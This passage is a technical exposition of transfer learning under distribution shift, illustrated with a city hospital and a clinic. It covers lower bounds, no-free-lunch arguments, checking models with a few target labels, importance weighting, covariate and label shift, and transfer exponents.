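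Suppose there are 20 types, the noise variance is 9 (a standard deviation of three days) and the clinic has 40 labelled patients. Then dσ²/n_Q = 4.5, and the clinic estimates the mean for each type from two patients, with a standard error of about 2.1 days. If the clinic somehow knows that ε₀ is 1, it can use the city's predictor and limit its excess risk to 1. To get a better guarantee from its own data, it would need more than about 180 labels, the number at which dσ²/n_Q also falls to 1 (again ignoring constants).

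If nothing limits ε₀, the minimum is always dσ²/n_Q, the target-only rate. The source is therefore useful only if we know, from outside the data, that the source-optimal predictor is not too bad on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe found a similar pattern for classification in their earlier paper, where the best rate is, up to constants, that of a learner who knows in advance which of the two samples to ignore. The weak modulus of transfer expresses this kind of knowledge more generally.

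A second theorem in *Help Me Help You* covers classification. In a simplified version with unlimited source data, two rare records each have probability ε₀ at the clinic. In the city both records indicate health, but at the clinic exactly one indicates illness, and a coin toss decides which. Every source-optimal predictor therefore errs on one record and has a target excess risk of exactly ε₀. If ε₀ is below 1/(8n_Q), the clinic's labelled sample probably contains neither record. For every learner, one outcome of the coin toss then leads to an excess risk of at least ε₀ with probability at least 1/8. With forty labels this argument covers only ε₀ up to about 0.003, but Hanneke and Kpotufe note that a longer one gives a bound of the form c · min{d/n_Q, ε₀}, which matches the bound for regression.

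### No free lunch, and what the coin assumes

The coin-toss proof is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four ways to label those two. Any prediction is right about both under one labelling, right about only one under two labellings, and wrong about both under the fourth, so its average error across the four labellings is 1/2.

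As in the larger coin-toss clinic example, a neighbour who has tasted all eight kinds does not help if the neighbour's taste is unrelated to the taste we want to predict.

Wolpert's theorem considers only inputs that the learner has not seen, and many readers take it to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good. The coin-toss proof, which counts every patient, shows only that the source data are useless. Learning can still succeed with about 2,300 target labels when d = 1,000.

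Critics of no-free-lunch theorems usually object to weighting all labellings equally, and the same criticism applies here. The proof needs only one bad labelling per learner, but that does not answer the criticism. For any learner and any 100 tested records, fewer than one labelling in 2,000 gives a risk below 0.40, so nearly all labellings in this family are bad. Whether bad labellings are also common in medicine depends on whether disease labels resemble the results of coin tosses.

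Suppose a fair coin toss set the label for each possible combination of ten findings. A thousand patients who shared nine findings and had the same disease would then be no evidence about a patient who shared those nine but differed from them on the tenth. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) generalizes this: under a uniform prior, which gives every labelling equal probability, training data has no bearing on the labels of unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the uniform prior as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

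Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used real data to test the assumption that labels are uniformly random. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a string with a regular pattern has low complexity. Almost no random labelling has low complexity. Of all the ways to label 1,000 records, at most one in 2^99 can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as compressors and shortened the labels of most of their tabular data sets, and of two standard image collections, far below the length that random labels would need. They rejected the assumption with extremely high confidence.

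This evidence undermines only one of the proof's two assumptions. If the clinic's rule is probably simple, the clinic has fewer rules to choose from and needs fewer labels of its own. But the invented-hospital argument applies to any restriction on the clinic's rule that does not involve the city, including simplicity, so a preference for simple rules does not make the source more useful.

The source helps only if the target rule is simple *given the source rule*, as it is for the clinic with one twist. The city's rule could be as complicated as 1,000 coin tosses, yet once the clinic knows it, specifying its own rule takes only a choice among 11 candidates, or about 3.5 bits. Many real shifts may well be like this, but that is an empirical claim about how hospitals differ, and the compressibility of labels within single data sets does not establish it.

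Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend ordinary learning differently, and their defence also shows what transfer lacks. They argue that a standard algorithm takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class the user chooses. Nobody can justify the choice of class in the abstract, but given the class, theory shows that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best rule in it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise accepts that every class fails in some situations and defends guarantees only relative to a class.

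This relative guarantee still holds under arbitrary shift if the clinic learns only from target data, because the clinic can compare its result with the best rule in H. To use the city's data, the clinic needs a third input, a set of permitted pairs (P, Q), because a hypothesis class restricts the rules but does not relate one population to another.

More sources do not remove the need for this third input. If the clinic's diagnoses are independent of the data from fifty hospitals, using all fifty helps no more than using one. Even when some sources are informative, the learner has to know which. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that a learner who knows how closely each source relates to the target can match or beat the minimax rate, but no algorithm that has only the source data can always reach that rate, however large the sample from each source.

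### How many labels count as few

The results do not rule out learning from a few target labels when the clinic's hypothesis class is small. Forty labels are plenty for learning a single cut-off, though few for learning the labels of 1,000 unrelated records. In the noise-free case, the number of labels needed is roughly d/ε, ignoring constants, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the excess risk allowed. Forty labels therefore suffice for an excess risk of 0.05 only if d is at most 2.

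Redko and colleagues point out that a single labelled target example would solve Ben-David and Urner's problem, because the learner there has only two rules to choose between. Source data are unnecessary for a class that small.

The best rule in a small class may still be poor, so shrinking the class does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the coin-toss clinic ranks its 1,000 records by some severity score and considers only cut-offs on that score. It can get close to the best cut-off with relatively few labels, but even the best cut-off is typically wrong for about 47 per cent of patients. A small class gives a strong guarantee of low *risk* only if there is reason to believe that it contains a good rule for the target.

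That reason often comes from the source. A clinic might consider only cut-offs on one blood protein because the protein predicts pneumonia well in the city. The clinic has then used source data to choose a small class, and that choice relies on the assumption that the protein predicts pneumonia the same way at the clinic.

### Checking a predictor needs far fewer labels

Although a few labels cannot produce a good predictor under arbitrary shift, they can show whether a given one is good. Suppose the clinic receives the city's finished model and tests it on n randomly chosen patients whose diagnoses played no part in building it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate differs from the true target risk by at most

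√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 100 patients and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 0.14. The formula does not include the source distribution or the model's VC dimension, so the result holds for any shift and for a model of any complexity.

The same 100 patients support a stronger conclusion if the model makes no mistakes on them. A model with a target risk of 3 per cent or more would make no mistakes on 100 patients less than 5 per cent of the time, so we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 3 per cent. With 40 patients, also without mistakes, the upper bound is about 7 per cent.

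At the coin-toss clinic, the city's model would typically get 50 of the 100 labeled patients wrong. The clinic could conclude that the model's risk is between 0.36 and 0.64, and it would be right to reject the model. But it could not replace it with anything much better, because the lowest expected error it could guarantee from the same 100 labels is 0.45.

The gap between checking and learning comes from the number of predictors that the labels have to judge at once. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound for lists of predictors. Applied in both directions to M predictors with equal weight, it replaces ln(2/δ) by ln(2M/δ). With 100 labels and 95 per cent confidence, the margins are as follows:

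| Predictors under test | Margin of error for all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 |
| all 2^1,000 labellings of 1,000 records | 1.87 |

A clinic can thus compare ten or even a thousand ready-made models on 100 patients and still get useful estimates. It cannot do this for every possible labelling of its records, because the margin of error would be 1.87, which rules out no error rate between 0 and 1. Learning with no restrictions on the rule means choosing among all these labellings. Checking one model to within 0.05 takes about 740 labels, however many possible records there are. The number of labels needed to learn a rule with an expected error of 0.05 grows from 2,300 for a thousand unrelated records to 2.3 million for a million.

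The margin for a single predictor applies only if the labels did not influence the predictor. If the clinic adjusts the city's model until it performs well on the 100 patients, the clinic has in effect searched through many models and needs a wider margin or new patients. The patients must also be a random sample of those on whom the clinic will use the model. If diagnoses are confirmed only in severe cases, the clinic will measure the risk only for severe cases.

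The clinic can use checking to choose between the city's model and one trained on its own labels, but picking the one that scores better can leave it with the worse model. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which all patients have the same record and slightly more than half, a share 1/2 + τ, are ill both in the city and at the clinic. Unlimited city data show that "ill" is the better guess. But if the clinic has fewer than about 1/τ² labels, healthy patients may by chance be in the majority both in the sample it uses to train its own model and in the sample it uses to compare the two. The clinic then discards the correct rule, and the resulting excess risk can be of order 1/√n_Q even though the city's model had none.

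The clinic can avoid this problem with a more cautious test, keeping the city's model unless its own does better by more than a margin that reflects the sampling error of its labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the chosen model's guarantee is then, up to constants, as good as the better of the guarantees from the clinic's labels alone and from the city's data alone. The clinic doesn't need to know in advance which is better. So even under arbitrary shift, a few target labels can protect the clinic from substantial negative transfer.

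## Assuming that only the inputs or only the class proportions shift

City data cannot help the coin-toss clinic because nothing links the two sets of diagnoses. Covariate shift and label shift each provide a link by holding one factor of the joint distribution fixed (q(y | x) for covariate shift, q(x | y) for label shift). Under either assumption, a learner can need no target labels, but only if the source also covers the target well enough.

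### Weighting source examples

The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the number of times likelier a record is at the clinic than in the city. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000, multiplies the loss on each source example by this ratio. For any predictor h, the expected weighted loss in the city is

E_P[w(x) · loss(h(x), y)] = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(y | x) · loss(h(x), y)
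 = Σ q(x) · q(y | x) · loss(h(x), y) = R_Q(h),

where the sums run over all pairs (x, y). The second line cancels p(x), which is possible only if every record that occurs at the clinic can also occur in the city. It also replaces p(y | x) by q(y | x), which is the covariate shift assumption. The average weighted loss on city patients is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

Suppose 20 per cent of city patients and 60 per cent of clinic patients are over 70, and the mix of records within each age group is the same in both places. City patients over 70 get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and younger ones get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If a model is wrong about 20 per cent of older patients and 5 per cent of younger ones, its source risk is 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.08. Its weighted risk is 0.2 · 3 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.14, which is its risk at the clinic.

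If the density ratio never exceeds B, the derivation also shows that a predictor's target risk is at most B times its source risk. As Ben-David points out, a learner that can bring its source risk close to zero then needs no target data, labelled or unlabelled. The guarantee is weak if noise keeps the source risk high. With B = 3, a source risk of 1 per cent limits the target risk to 3 per cent, but a source risk of 20 per cent limits it only to 60 per cent.

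With enough source data, weights are also unnecessary if some rule in the class makes the best prediction for every record, because that rule is best under both distributions. Weights matter when the class is too simple to contain such a rule, because the best rule in the class then depends on which patients are common. Urner (2013) proved in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that a learner that must return a rule from such a class can fail if it ignores the target inputs, even under covariate shift with a bounded density ratio.

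### Effective sample size

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one sample if a few examples carry most of the weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the source mean of the squared ratio, E_P[w²], governs this error. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted estimate is at most E_P[w²]/n, so n source examples are worth roughly

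n / E_P[w²]

ordinary ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. In the age example, E_P[w²] = 0.2 · 9 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 2, so 10,000 city records count as 5,000.

The divisor can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a record has k independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the clinic's mean is 0.3 higher than the city's on every one. For a single measurement, w(x) = exp(0.3x − 0.045), and the source mean of its square is exp(0.09). Because the measurements are independent, these means multiply, so the divisor for the whole record is exp(0.09k).

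| Measurements (k) | Divisor | A million source examples count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 914,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 407,000 |
| 50 | 90 | 11,100 |
| 100 | 8,100 | about 120 |
| 200 | 66 million | less than one |

With a difference of 0.3 in each measurement, someone guessing whether a patient comes from the city or the clinic would be right only 56 per cent of the time from one measurement, but 93 per cent of the time from 100. With 100 measurements, half of the clinic's patients would also fall in a region that contains only about one city patient in 740. Those few city patients receive weights above 90 and largely determine the estimate.

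The problem is worse if the target is more spread out than the source. For Gaussians, E_P[w²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained weighted linear classifiers on mixtures of Gaussians with ratios above and below this threshold. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew, but at 0.3 it was still close to 50 per cent with 5,000 examples.

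Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. In the same experiment at a ratio of 0.75, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1 per cent of the weights, when it made performance worse. Cortes and colleagues did better by sorting examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight. With one example per group this is ordinary importance weighting, and with a single group it is no weighting, so the number of groups sets the trade-off between bias and variance.

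Under covariate shift, a large enough source sample can replace all the target labels. In the noisy case with VC dimension 10 and an excess risk of 0.05, target-only learning takes about 4,000 labels, ignoring constants. About 10,000 city records could replace them if the divisor is 2.5, but about 32 million would be needed if it is 8,100.

These figures apply to weighting, and another method may need fewer examples to learn the same task. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* measures the difficulty with a transfer exponent, which describes how quickly the source thins out around typical target inputs. For example, let the target be uniform between −1 and 1 and the source density proportional to x². The interval within 0.1 of zero then holds 10 per cent of the target but only 0.1 per cent of the source. E_P[w²] is infinite, yet a learner that predicts from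 the nearest examples can still use the source, because source examples are scarce only in a small region. The transfer exponent for this pair is 2.

If the density ratio is bounded, the exponent is 0, and target labels improve the rate only if they far outnumber the source examples. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, the exponent is infinite and source labels add almost nothing. The paper also suggests that well-separated Gaussians may be hard for every method when the learner assumes only that the probability of each label varies smoothly. A learner that knows more, for example that the label depends linearly on the measurements, could fit the unweighted city data and extrapolate. To account for such prior knowledge, Dong and colleagues propose measuring how uncertain the target labels remain given the data and the prior, and they prove that this measure sets a lower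 bound on any learner's risk.

### When the density ratio is unknown

Cortes and colleagues assume that the learner knows the density ratio, but a clinic has to estimate it from records. Ben-David and Urner's bound shows how hard this estimation can be. It grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, even though the learner is choosing between only two rules.

In the example behind that bound, the clinic's patients have only an unknown half of the possible records, so the density ratio is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest. If the clinic knew the ratio for each record, a single city patient with ratio 2 would reveal the right rule. Any method that reliably estimated the ratio at every point would therefore solve the problem, and must also need samples as large as the bound requires. Urner explains that this is why the bound does not contradict the guarantees for importance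 weighting.

Most of the data can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner's algorithm uses unlabelled target records to decide which source examples to keep, so the number of labelled examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the number of possible inputs. But the unlabelled sample has to be very large. In the example, s city diagnoses and t undiagnosed clinic records produce on average s · t/|X| matches, where |X| is the number of possible records. With 1.1 trillion possible records and 1,000 city diagnoses, the clinic needs about 1.1 billion undiagnosed records to expect one match.

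Real measurements rarely match exactly, but similar patients often have the same diagnosis, so a learner could try to use near matches. Urner proved that using near matches does not remove the problem in high dimensions. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and patients with opposite diagnoses are always at least half a unit apart. For moderate accuracy and confidence, the learner still needs about 49,000 examples across the two samples with 20 features, and 2.9 billion with 40.

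Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *Domain adaptation*, obtained a positive result for low dimensions. Their learner gives each clinic patient the diagnosis of the most similar city patient. The result relies on a condition they call probabilistic Lipschitzness, under which few patients are close to someone with the opposite diagnosis. Let φ(r) be an upper bound on the share of target patients who have an oppositely labelled neighbour within distance r. Divide the space of records into boxes of side γ, and suppose that each box has at least C times as much probability in the source as in the target. In the version that Urner gives for noise-free labels, the learner's expected target risk with n source examples and k features is at most

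φ(γ√k) + 1/(γ^k · n · e · C), where e ≈ 2.718.

The learner can go wrong in two ways, and each term limits one of them. A patient's box may contain a city patient with the opposite diagnosis, who is at most γ√k away. Or the box may contain no city patient, which is unlikely for boxes that hold much of the target distribution, because the source covers them too.

With two features, boxes of side 0.05, C = 1/2 and 10,000 city patients, the second term is about 0.03. If 2 per cent of clinic patients are within 0.07 of someone with the opposite diagnosis, the expected risk is at most about 5 per cent. The learner uses no target data and needs no density ratio. But with ten features and boxes of the same size, keeping the second term at 0.03 would take about 256 trillion city patients.

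### What can break covariate shift

Covariate shift fails if the record omits something that affects the diagnosis and differs between the two places. Suppose that in both places 40 per cent of patients over 70 with a fever have pneumonia, compared with 10 per cent of younger ones. Covariate shift then holds for records that include age. But if the records omit age, and 20 per cent of feverish patients in the city and 60 per cent at the clinic are over 70, a fever means a 16 per cent chance of pneumonia in the city and 28 per cent at the clinic.

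Recording more about each patient makes covariate shift more plausible but overlap less likely, as Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) observe in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Removing features restores overlap, at the risk of removing one that the covariate shift assumption depends on. Ben David and colleagues proved that, without overlap, re-weighting can cause failure on one task and success on another that looks identical in the data.

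Unlabelled data can reveal a lack of overlap, at least for groups of patients. Urner proved that a learner can estimate the ratio of source to target probability over all boxes that hold more than a set share of the target, and that the sample size needed does not depend on the distributions. No such test exists for covariate shift itself, because unlabelled target data contain no information about q(y | x) unless something else links it to q(x).

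A few target labels can test the covariate shift assumption and the estimated weights together. If weighting predicts a target risk of 0.14 and the model errs on 35 of 100 randomly chosen clinic patients, either the weights are badly wrong or the assumption is false. Agreement is weaker evidence, since overestimating the risk for some groups of patients can cancel out underestimating it for others.

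City diagnoses may also be missing for a reason. Doctors order X-rays mainly for patients they already suspect of having pneumonia, so the diagnosed patients are not a random sample even of the city. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend importance weighting to this case by estimating the target risk as the source mean of

(q(x)/p(x)) · (D/π(x)) · loss,

where D is 1 if the patient has a confirmed diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability that a city patient with record x gets one. If a type of patient is three times as common at the clinic and only a quarter of such patients in the city have a diagnosis, each diagnosed one gets a weight of 3 · 4 = 12.

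The method requires both factors to be bounded and testing to depend only on what the record contains. Like covariate shift, the second condition cannot be tested directly from the data. To reduce errors from estimated weights, Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a model of each record's expected loss. On intensive-care records from many hospitals, their estimates were closer to the true target risk than those of methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method evaluates a finished model without target labels, so a clinic could save its own labels for testing the assumptions.

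### Correcting for changed class proportions

Under label shift, the learner has to estimate one number per class instead of a ratio for every possible record. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to get these numbers from the errors of any fixed classifier, even an inaccurate one.

Suppose that the city's model flags 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of patients without it. Its prediction depends only on the record, and under label shift the records of ill patients have the same distribution in both places, as do those of healthy patients. The two rates are therefore the same at the clinic. If a share π of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, the model flags a share

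0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

of them. Suppose it flags 34 per cent. Solving for π gives (0.34 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2, so 20 per cent of the clinic's patients have pneumonia.

With more classes, the same argument gives one equation for each predicted class i:

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) · w_j, with w_j = q(y = j)/p(y = j).

The learner estimates the left side from unlabelled target records. It estimates the probabilities p(ŷ = i, y = j), which form the confusion matrix, from labelled source data that it did not use for training. It then solves for the weights w_j, which it can use to weight the source examples and retrain, or to correct the model's predicted probabilities.

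The method works if every class in the target also occurs in the source and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertibility means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. A model that flags ill and healthy patients equally often would flag the same share at every clinic, whatever the disease rate.

A nearly non-invertible matrix makes the estimate imprecise. With 5,000 clinic records, the share of flagged patients has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 gives a standard error of about 1 point for π, ignoring error in the two rates. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.4, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 7 points. The general version of this divisor is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which appears in the error bound of Lipton and colleagues. They suggest choosing the classifier that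 makes this value largest, which requires only source data.

The clinic would need about 1,750 diagnosed records to estimate π by counting as accurately as it can from 5,000 undiagnosed ones. Counting 40 diagnoses would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The clinic saves even more labels by no longer having to learn a rule from its own data, since the city's data and the ratios determine q(y | x) for every record.

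Weighting by class also reduces the effective sample size much less than weighting by record does. The divisor is now the sum of q(y)²/p(y) over the classes, which does not depend on the number of features. Lipton and colleagues describe a model trained when 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia. If the rate rose to 5 per cent in an outbreak, the divisor would be about 3.4, and a million source examples would still count as nearly 300,000.

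### What can break label shift

The label shift assumption fails if the same disease produces different records at the clinic, for instance because patients seek care later or the X-ray machine is older. Lipton and colleagues note that an unrecorded variable that affects both the record and the diagnosis violates this assumption and the covariate shift assumption.

Unlike covariate shift, label shift can be refuted with unlabelled data. In the example, label shift implies that the model flags between 20 and 90 per cent of the clinic's patients, whatever the disease rate. If it flags 10 per cent of a large sample, the assumption is false. A stricter test uses each patient's whole record. Under label shift, weighting the city's records by w_j, so that ill and healthy patients appear in the estimated proportions, should give the same distribution as the clinic's records. Lipton and colleagues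 propose comparing the two with a kernel two-sample test, a standard way to detect differences between high-dimensional samples.

Passing the test does not prove that the assumption holds. If the clinic's records had the same distribution as the city's but every diagnosis was reversed, the method would find no change in the proportions and the test would find no discrepancy. But a model with no errors in the city would be wrong about every clinic patient. A few target labels would reveal the reversal.

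### Shifts by group and label

Neither assumption suits a record that mixes causes and effects of a disease. Pneumonia causes a cough but does not cause old age, so label shift fails when the target clinic has older patients. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, divide the record into group features x₁, such as age, and other features x₂, such as symptoms, and assume only that q(x₂ | y, x₁) = p(x₂ | y, x₁). Within each age group, pneumonia has the same symptoms in both clinics, but the age mix and the rate of pneumonia at each age can change.

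With a few discrete groups, the clinic can apply the confusion-matrix correction to each group separately. Suppose that a quarter of its patients are over 70, and that the model's true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.9 and 0.2 in both age groups. If the model flags 55 per cent of the older patients and 27 per cent of the younger ones, the estimated rates of pneumonia are 50 per cent for the older group and 10 per cent for the younger. Overall, the model still flags 34 per cent of patients, and 20 per cent have pneumonia. If pneumonia was equally common in both age groups in the city, a single correction for everyone would make the predicted probabilities too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

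For continuous group features, Cheng and colleagues assume that the ratio of target to source probability has the form exp(α_y + β_y · x₁), with separate constants for each label. Setting both β's to zero gives ordinary label shift. They first fit a logistic regression to the labelled source data, then choose the constants that best account for the differences between source and target inputs. The method improved target predictions without target labels in simulations and on bird images, where the background was the group feature.

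The symptoms must still help predict the disease within a group. Cheng and colleagues require the source probability of disease to vary with x₂ at several values of x₁, at least two if x₁ is age alone. Finer groups make the assumption more plausible, but they leave fewer records in each group and less information for the symptoms to add. If the group features determined the probability of disease, the records in a group would look the same whatever its disease rate, and only target labels could reveal that rate.

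## Assuming a bound on how far source and target risks diverge

Covariate shift and label shift each restrict what can change between the city and the clinic. Another approach allows any change, including in q(y | x), and limits only its effect on risk. It assumes a predictor that does well in the city cannot do too badly at the clinic.

### The weak modulus of transfer

Hanneke and Kpotufe express this assumption through the weak modulus of transfer,

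δ(ε) = the largest E_Q(h) over all h in H with E_P(h) ≤ ε.

Suppose the class contains only four rules:

| Rule | Excess risk in the city | Excess risk at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If ε < 0.01, only A qualifies, so δ(ε) = 0.02. If 0.01 ≤ ε < 0.10, the worst qualifying rule is B, so δ(ε) = 0.05. If ε ≥ 0.10, the worst qualifying rule is D, so δ(ε) = 0.20.

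A learner that reaches source excess risk ε_P therefore has target excess risk at most δ(ε_P). More source data reduce ε_P but do not change the function δ. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* describes this and similar comparisons as fixed properties of the source-target pair.

### Familiar distances as bounds on the modulus

In practice, people usually assume that some distance between P and Q is small. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that many common distances give an upper bound on δ.

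The simplest measure of divergence is G, the largest value of |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| over all h in H. The source and target risks of any rule in H differ by at most G. This applies to both the learner's rule and the best target rule, so δ(ε) ≤ ε + 2G. If G is 0.03, a rule whose risk is within 0.01 of the best in the city has a risk within 0.07 of the best at the clinic.

Other assumptions give these bounds:

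| Assumption | Upper bound on δ(ε) |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy disc(P, Q) and joint error λ | ε + disc(P, Q) + λ + (lowest source risk − lowest target risk) |
| Covariate shift, density ratio at most B, and a rule in H that is best for every record | B · ε |
| Wasserstein distance W between the inputs (squared loss) | ε + 8MLW |
| Covariance ratio κ (linear regression) | κ · ε |
| Transfer exponent ρ with constant C | (C · ε)^(1/ρ) |

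The last two rows also assume that the best source predictor is best on the target.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of inputs into the other. The bound that uses it requires the mean label given an input to be the same function in source and target, and that function must belong to H. Predictions must lie between −M and M and change by at most L per unit of input. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient's stay will differ from the average, with M = 5 and L = 0.1 days per year of age. If the clinic's patients are all five years older, the bound adds 8 · 5 · 0.1 · 5 = 20 to the excess risk, equivalent to an error of about 4.5 days. This is very pessimistic if the class contains only straight lines, because a line that is exactly right for city patients of various ages is also right for older patients.

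The covariance ratio measures how much more the features vary at the clinic than in the city. With one feature, the excess risk of a linear predictor is the squared error in its coefficient times the mean square of the feature. If that mean square is 1 in the city and 4 at the clinic, the predictor's excess risk is four times as large at the clinic. With several features, κ is the largest ratio for any combination of them, so it is very large if some combination hardly varies in the city.

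### No better than the more useful dataset

Suppose we know only that δ(ε) ≤ f(ε) for some function f. Let ε_P be the best rate for learning P from the source sample, and ε_Q the best rate for learning Q from the target sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, for every learner, some permitted pair (P, Q) has an expected target excess risk of at least a constant times

min{ε_Q, f(ε_P)}.

The full dependence on the VC dimension holds only if f does not shrink much faster than ε. So, up to constants, the best guarantee is the one available to a learner who knows which dataset is less useful and ignores it.

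The proof again uses a coin for each of d kinds of patient, but now the same coins affect the diagnoses in both places. Each coin determines whether illness is slightly more or slightly less likely than health. Hanneke and Kpotufe make these effects just too small to detect from either sample alone. Together, the samples contain at most twice as much information about the coins as the more informative sample, which is still too little to detect the effects if the constants are chosen suitably.

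The cautious test between the city's model and the clinic's own, described earlier, matches this bound without knowing δ, and so does another method. For each sample, the learner lists the rules whose performance is close enough to the best that chance could explain the gap. If a rule is on both lists, the learner returns it. That rule's target excess risk is at most ε_Q because it is on the target list, and at most δ(ε_P) because it is on the source list. If the lists do not overlap, the learner returns the rule that did best on the target sample, which is then better on the target than the near-optimal source rules. Pooling the samples doesn't work. If every diagnosis is reversed and the city has more records, the pooled data favour the city's rule and the learner is wrong about every clinic patient.

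Combining datasets can still help when the learner knows more than a bound on δ. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds some settings where the best rate matches that of the better dataset alone, and others where it is faster and depends on both sample sizes. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a regression problem where using both datasets gives a strictly faster rate than using either alone, even if the learner receives only the trained source model. Hanneke and Kpotufe's strong modulus, which is restricted to predictors that already do fairly well on the target, can also give faster rates.

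### Transfer exponents

The transfer exponent ρ describes how quickly target excess risk falls as source excess risk falls. In their earlier paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe define it by the condition

E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h) for every h in H,

where C is a constant. With ρ = 1, the two risks shrink in proportion. With ρ = 2, a hundredfold reduction in source excess risk guarantees only a tenfold reduction on the target.

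For n_P source labels and n_Q target labels, the best rate over all pairs with a given ρ of at least 1 is, up to constants and logarithms,

min{(d/n_P)^(1/((2 − β_P)ρ)), (d/n_Q)^(1/(2 − β_Q))}.

The parameters β_P and β_Q lie between 0 and 1 and describe how noisy the labels are. Zero gives the slow rate of ordinary noisy learning, and 1 the fast rate of learning without noise. Near the noise-free limit, the formula becomes min{(d/n_P)^(1/ρ), d/n_Q}. For d = 10 and a million source labels, ignoring constants:

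| ρ | Excess risk from the source alone | Target labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 180 |

By the same formula, forty target labels give an excess risk of 0.25, and one million source labels give a lower excess risk as long as ρ is below about 8. But at ρ = 4, the clinic would need 16 million source labels to halve the excess risk it gets with one million.

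The last column stays the same at any noise level, as long as source and target are equally noisy. Source labels are worth more if they are cleaner than target labels. For example, when ρ = 2, the source is noise-free and the target is fully noisy, a million source labels are worth about a million target labels.

### Easy in one direction, hard in the other

Suppose the right cut-off for a blood protein is 0 on some scale, and clinic patients are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The city hospital sees mostly clear cases, so the density of its patients over the same range is proportional to their distance from the cut-off. A rule that misplaces the cut-off by t misclassifies a share t/2 of clinic patients but only t²/2 of city patients. At t = 0.02, that is 1 per cent of clinic patients and 0.02 per cent of city patients.

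The transfer exponent from city to clinic is therefore 2. From clinic to city it is 1/2, because the clinic has many patients near the cut-off, where labels are most informative. Hanneke and Kpotufe call exponents below 1 super-transfer, since source labels can then give a faster rate than target labels. The exponent used earlier for covariate shift measures only how the source density thins out, so it starts at 0 and equals 1 from city to clinic. The discrepancy is 0.25 in both directions, so it does not distinguish between them.

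A large discrepancy need not prevent transfer either. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a source spread evenly between 0 and 2, a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correct cut-off of 1/2 in both. No rule's target risk is more than twice its source risk, and ρ = 1. But the discrepancy is 1/2, so the three-term bound allows a rule with no source errors to be wrong about half of the target. The discrepancy is large because of pairs of cut-offs such as 0 and 1, which enough source data would rule out.

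Transfer can be easy even if source and target have no inputs in common. Suppose the clinic records the same measurements as the city, but in units that double every number. A linear rule whose boundary passes through the origin gives each patient the same diagnosis in either unit. If source inputs lie on one sphere and target inputs on another twice as large, the density ratio is infinite, but any such rule has the same risk on both. Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, concludes that closeness between source and target is sufficient for easy transfer but not necessary.

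Taking the largest risk gap only over rules with low source excess risk removes much of this pessimism. The restricted measure is about as informative as the modulus, except in cases of super-transfer.

### Conditional drift of limited size

Some papers limit the change in q(y | x) itself. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) assumes that inputs have nearly the same distribution in the source and the target, and that the likelier label for each input is the same in both, though its probability can differ. The paper's example is crowdsourcing, where many members of the public and a few experts label the same kind of images.

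If η_P(x) and η_Q(x) are the probabilities of label 1 in source and target, Cai and Wei require

|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ C · |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^γ.

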